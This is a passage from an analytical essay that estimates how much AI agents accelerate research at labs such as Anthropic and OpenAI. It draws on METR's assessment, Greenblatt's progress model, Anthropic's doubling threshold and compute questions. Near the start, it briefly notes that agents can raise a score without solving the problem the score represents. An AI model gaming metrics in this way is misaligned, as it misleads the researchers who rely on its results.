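However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Good scoring rules make a researcher's judgement less important, because agents can try many ideas and keep whatever works instead of having to guess in advance which are promising.

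The results also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An agent can raise a score without solving the problem the score was meant to represent, and deciding whether that has happened is a large part of senior researchers' work. In this project, the agents took over designing experiments but not choosing what to measure.

### Work without a clear score

AI is also improving at work that software can't mark automatically. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November 2026 tests useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 performed "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

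It is odd that models could be slightly above the bar without producing anything useful. Perhaps an evaluation can meet METR's minimum standard even if METR's staff wouldn't choose to run it. Either way, the change over the year makes it risky to assume the current weakness is permanent. Matt Putz, who worked on the tests, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

An earlier METR assessment, the *june 2026 progress report* (2026), found a similar split. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks in areas where progress is easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement. METR groups strategic judgement with acting covertly and anticipating opponents, so the category is broader than research.

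In interviews for OpenAI's November report, staff still criticised agents' research judgement and complained about sloppy output. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered. But The Rundown AI reports that they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

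So by late 2026, the important ideas at frontier labs no longer came only from people. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. An agent might suggest twenty changes to a training method, and a researcher might recognise one of them as valuable. The agent helped to generate that insight, but the researcher supplied the judgement that made it useful. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

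Evidence from Anthropic is similar. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". This finding covers only work without human involvement, so AI may already be helping with important decisions at Anthropic.

OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. That share is a poor measure of how often researchers ask AI for advice on plans, because a research plan might fill a page while the code for it fills hundreds. Planning would be a tiny share of the text even if researchers discussed every plan with an agent.

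### Can researchers direct more work instead?

Anthropic argues that even if AI never matches senior researchers' judgement, it could let them apply that judgement to more work. It imagines people spending most of their time setting direction, which it estimates is less than a tenth of all the work, while Claude does the rest. Each person would then steer far more work.

The possible gain depends on how much time a person spent directing work. Someone who spent 5% of the week on it could in principle direct 20 times as much work by doing nothing else, while a senior researcher who already spent 60% of the week on it could direct only 1.7 times as much. If Anthropic's argument is right, people who used to do mainly execution could therefore gain the most, provided their judgement is good enough to direct so much work.

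Senior researchers could gain more if extra experiments can replace some of their judgement. Suppose a researcher's favourite idea each week has a one in five chance of working, while each idea they would normally reject has a one in ten chance. Testing only the favourite gives an average of 0.2 successes a week. If agents let the researcher also test four of the rejected ideas, the average triples to 0.2 + (4 × 0.1) = 0.6 without any improvement in judgement.

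This possibility makes a big difference to the estimate. The table at the start of this section gives someone whose work is 60% judgement an uplift of 1.6x, on the assumption that each piece of work needs as much judgement as before. The same tenfold speedup gives 10^0.4, or about 2.5x, if extra execution can partly make up for a lack of judgement, as in the earlier calculations of value uplift.

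Researchers at OpenAI seem to be running more work in parallel. More than two-thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents in October, and experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, and neither figure measures how much researchers learned from the additional experiments.

In a survey in OpenAI's November report, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means the other 60% with agents would be as useful as the full team without them, an uplift of about 1.7x per person. But people may give up colleagues more readily in a survey than in practice, and they might first give up staff who mostly carry out other people's plans. In that case, the answer would reflect the value of execution more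 than the value of senior judgement.

AI can now also save senior people some of the time they spend on work other than coding. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at troubleshooting the company's research systems, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Calculations miss savings like this when they assume that AI reduces only the time spent on execution.

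On the other hand, more results mean more checking. When OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematics in October, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can find such an error by reading the proof, but AI researchers may have to repeat an experiment to find out that its result is wrong.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. It also thinks computing power may become a tighter limit. If so, running more experiments will become a poorer substitute for judgement, because each one will use computing power that could have gone to testing another idea.

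Judgement therefore probably limits some senior researchers much more than others. Someone who runs many small experiments with clear scores can let agents try ideas that are individually unlikely to work, and could gain a lot even if their own judgement gets no faster. A researcher choosing between a few very expensive training runs can't do that, and would gain mainly from better advice on those choices. The best measurements of such advice so far come from debugging sessions and from outdated models.

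## What have outside assessors concluded about labs as a whole?

METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Under one rough model, AI would have to make the company's staff about 4 times as productive to have that effect. That figure is an average for the whole company, so senior researchers could have gained much more or much less.

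### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's independent assessment, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, ending in late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

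METR called this access unprecedented, but it had limits. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic didn't pay METR, though it supplied free AI usage for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

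METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of method | 1.1x to 2.9x |
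| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR |

At 1.9x, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at its old rate in one year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the newest internal models, which the public can't use, raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Based on public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

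METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Only the first would presumably make 1.9x an overestimate.

AP (2026) reported the finding as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower, because it covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely scores on those tasks track broader real-world ability. The best models also increasingly score too close to the maximum for the benchmarks to separate them well.

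METR based its overall judgement on more than the index, but Anthropic redacted much of the other evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

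### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR's 80% figure is a guess that METR calls substantially uncertain, and its reasons for the figure are redacted. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors contributed, especially in late 2025.

One such factor may be that progress became easier to make. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to gains from reinforcement learning, which would have arrived even if researchers had worked no faster. If that is right, AI assistance probably accounted for a smaller share a year ago than it does now.

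According to the public findings, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Any speed-up there therefore came mostly from AI helping people. Some of those people were probably senior, but METR doesn't publish separate acceleration figures for the stages of model training. Those figures would have helped because the stages differ in how much judgement they need.

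### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic has its own reason to track whether progress has doubled. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risks from its models, doubling is the mark of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, the policy has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
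- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

The company's statements moved towards the threshold quickly during 2026.

| Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| April | Doubling would take about ten times the uplift it was observing |
| August, public risk report | AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
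| August, private version | Central estimate just below 2x, though more than 2x was plausible |
| September, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| November, share-sale filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |

The April estimate was probably too high. Anthropic had just reported a 4x productivity uplift from its staff poll, so ten times that would be 40x. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt calculated that a serial labour acceleration of only about 5x would be enough. He acknowledged that Anthropic might have meant something looser, such as the point at which staff would answer "40x" in a survey.

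By August the disagreement was much smaller. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the risk report, which METR read. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

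An uncertainty range of 1.3x to 3x is too wide to distinguish 1.97x from 2x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

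Crossing the threshold would be little evidence of how much AI speeds up senior researchers. The second condition distinguishes the effect of AI from that of computing power, but doesn't distinguish between groups of staff. An agent restarting failed training runs overnight counts towards the threshold in the same way as a senior researcher choosing better experiments. Whose work AI speeds up matters a lot if AI greatly accelerates research well before automating it fully. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that possibility.

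### From faster staff to faster progress

A lab whose staff work 4 times as fast doesn't produce better models 4 times as fast. Researchers still have to wait for experiments, and part of each model's improvement comes from spending more on training. Greenblatt's formula for research progress, given earlier, covers the first effect, and a second step adds the other:

research progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

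AI progress = ⅔ × research progress + ⅓

L is serial labour acceleration and C is the factor by which computing power for experiments rises above its usual trend. The first line gives the rate at which the lab discovers better methods. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to such discoveries and the other third to larger training runs, which he assumes keep growing at their old pace.

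The table applies the model to his own estimate for Anthropic in the spring and to the staff poll figure, assuming no extra computing power.

| Labour acceleration | Research progress | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x, Greenblatt's estimate | 1.55^0.55 = 1.27x | ⅔ × 1.27 + ⅓ = about 1.2x |
| 4x, the staff poll | 4^0.55 = 2.14x | ⅔ × 2.14 + ⅓ = about 1.75x |

The result depends most on the exponents, and Greenblatt is unsure of them. A 4x labour acceleration speeds up AI progress by only 1.3x if the exponent on labour is 0.3 instead of 0.55, and by 2.1x if it is 0.7.

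The form of the equation could also be wrong. It assumes that faster staff can partly make up for scarce computing power, however fast they become. If labour is a poorer substitute for computing power than the equation assumes, each further gain in labour adds less. Greenblatt expects the equation to work reasonably well for increases of less than about 30x. He also leaves out diminishing returns, the tendency for discoveries to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

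An individual's speedup also shrinks before it enters the formula, because L describes the company's staff as a whole. Anthropic has reported that human code review became a bottleneck. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two hours to review, and AI makes the writing 8 times as fast. The writing now takes one hour, but with review the change takes three hours of people's time instead of ten, a speedup of 3.3x. If the reviewers are mostly senior, they may also have more changes to review than before, and would then delay colleagues who had gained more from AI than the reviewers had.

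### What would doubling require?

Running the same model backwards gives the labour acceleration implied by METR's estimate of progress. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it raised the rate of progress from 1x to 1.8x. Research progress would then have to be 2.2x, since ⅔ × 2.2 + ⅓ = 1.8. The next table repeats the calculation for METR's central estimate and for the two values that would not surprise METR.

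| Overall rate of progress | Part due to AI, at 80% | Labour acceleration needed, exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.55x | 1.75x | 2.8x |
| 2x | 1.8x | 3.1x | 4.2x | 14x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 5.7x | 9.3x | 59x |

The central figure is 4.2x, but anything from about 1.5x to more than 10x fits the evidence. The highest values are hard to believe, so probably either progress has not tripled or labour matters more than an exponent of 0.3 implies. METR's figure of 1.4x, from the analysis that included all developers' models, would require labour to accelerate by only about 2x. Kwa estimates an acceleration of more than 2x from coding agents alone, which would be enough to account for METR's figure.

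Cotra's estimate of about 10x is higher for two reasons. First, she gives labour and computing power equal weight, so doubling or tripling the rate of discovery takes a labour acceleration of 4x to 9x. Second, she includes diminishing returns. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in computing power made up for discoveries getting harder, and progress stayed roughly steady. Once progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy discoveries faster than hiring can make up for, so AI has to help more each month to maintain the new rate.

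This second argument seems right in direction, but the size of the effect is largely guesswork. The acceleration had lasted a year at most when Cotra wrote, and she believes AI drove it for only part of that time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a timelines model that falls between the two. In the spring, Greenblatt understood that model to require a labour acceleration of about 8x for AI progress to double.

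Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the uplift of about 12x that Anthropic's staff now informally report from internal models. But earlier self-reports were probably too high. The corrections applied earlier to the staff poll were 1.5 for overestimation and 1.5 to 2.1 for task substitution, and dividing 12x by both gives 3.8x to 5.3x. That range includes the 4.2x from Greenblatt's model, but the corrections are based on other people using older tools, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

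All these figures are far above the 1.55x that Greenblatt estimated in the spring. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. AI may have become much more useful to researchers in six months, the spring estimate may have been too low, or benchmark scores may have risen faster than the underlying research advanced.

### The same result with more computing power

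The calculation so far assumes that Anthropic's researchers had no more computing power for experiments than the old trend implied. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely. Researchers who can write and launch experiments faster can use more chips, so a sensible company would give them more.

In Greenblatt's formula, if labour acceleration and experiment compute both rise by a factor K, research progress rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. The 2.2x increase in research progress would then need a labour acceleration of only 2.2x instead of 4.2x. Labour would account for 55% of the acceleration METR attributes to AI, or 44% of the whole acceleration, which is how Tadepalli arrives at a share below half.

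METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle this. Training compute goes into building a model, while experiment compute goes into testing ideas for it, and a company can expand one faster than the other. Davidson nevertheless assumes that compute growth has not accelerated. He concludes that faster labour alone roughly doubled the pace, which would rule out the strongest claims that a lack of chips holds research back. If Tadepalli is right, researchers also had more chips to work with, so the doubling is much weaker evidence against those claims.

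Tadepalli's argument assumes that Anthropic did what a company ought to do, but Anthropic may not have been able to. Chips are expensive, and chips used for experiments can't be used to train models or serve customers. If Anthropic increased experiment compute by less than K, the labour acceleration would be between 2.2x and 4.2x.

Anthropic might not have wanted the extra chips if AI hadn't sped up its researchers, so whether to credit AI for them depends partly on how you count. But an estimate of how much AI speeds up a researcher should exclude the gain from extra chips. If AI doubles a researcher's output and the researcher also gets twice as many chips, AI has not made them 4 times as productive.

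Better data may come from the reporting Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Labs would report how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment. Even complete figures on compute and AI-led work would not show how the remaining gains divide between senior and junior staff.

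### Other signs of acceleration

METR also analysed pretraining loss in November 2026 and found that it was falling faster than before. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is a useful second measure because it doesn't depend on which benchmarks an assessor picks. But a lab can reduce loss with more computing power, better data or better methods. To link a faster fall to AI assistance, an assessor would have to subtract the effects of computing power and data, and still wouldn't know whether the better methods came from senior researchers, their colleagues or agents.

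In the same month, the AI Futures Project published its own estimate of AI's effect on research at one lab. Like METR's assessment, it concerns a lab's overall speed, so it can't test the expertise gradient directly. The group seems more confident than Davidson that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson still thinks it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later. If it does, further gains for researchers would have less effect on a lab's progress, and assessments of whole labs would become a worse guide to how much individuals gain.

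### How much could senior researchers have gained?

A company-wide figure limits what senior researchers' gains could be, though it can't measure them. If a lab's output depends equally on senior researchers and on everyone else, by the square-root rule used earlier, the company's labour acceleration is the square root of the product of the two groups' uplifts. The table gives the uplift that everyone else would need if senior researchers gained 1.5x or 2x, the cut-offs for a small and a large gain.

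| Company-wide labour acceleration | Others' uplift if senior researchers gain 1.5x | Others' uplift if senior researchers gain 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75x, from the low end of METR's range | 2.0x | 1.5x |
| 2.2x, with Tadepalli's extra compute | 3.2x | 2.4x |
| 4.2x, from METR's central estimate | 12x | 8.8x |
| 10x, Cotra's estimate | 67x | 50x |

If the company-wide figure is 2.2x or less, a small gain for senior researchers is plausible, because their colleagues would need an uplift of only about 3x, which is lower than the median answer in Anthropic's poll from March. At 4.2x, a small gain is harder to believe, because everyone else would have to be getting 12 times as much done. At 10x, it is close to impossible under this rule.

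The equal split is an assumption. If more than half of a lab's progress depends on senior researchers, a small gain for them is even harder to reconcile with a large one for the company. If a quarter does, the others would need a gain of only 5.9x to bring the company to 4.2x.

"Everyone else" also includes any agents that work with little supervision, and AI already led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August. A few engineers who manage hundreds of agents could account for a very large uplift even if no typical colleague became 12 times as productive. Senior researchers might then gain little while the rest of the lab sped up dramatically.

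Experiments on individuals could separate these explanations. METR's pilot randomly assigned each participant an AI model to use on a fixed research task. If senior and junior researchers did the same task with the same time and computing power, neither their choice of projects nor a larger share of the company's chips could explain why one group gained more from a better model. But because the pilot compares one model with another, it would show who gains most from better AI, not who gains most from having AI at all.
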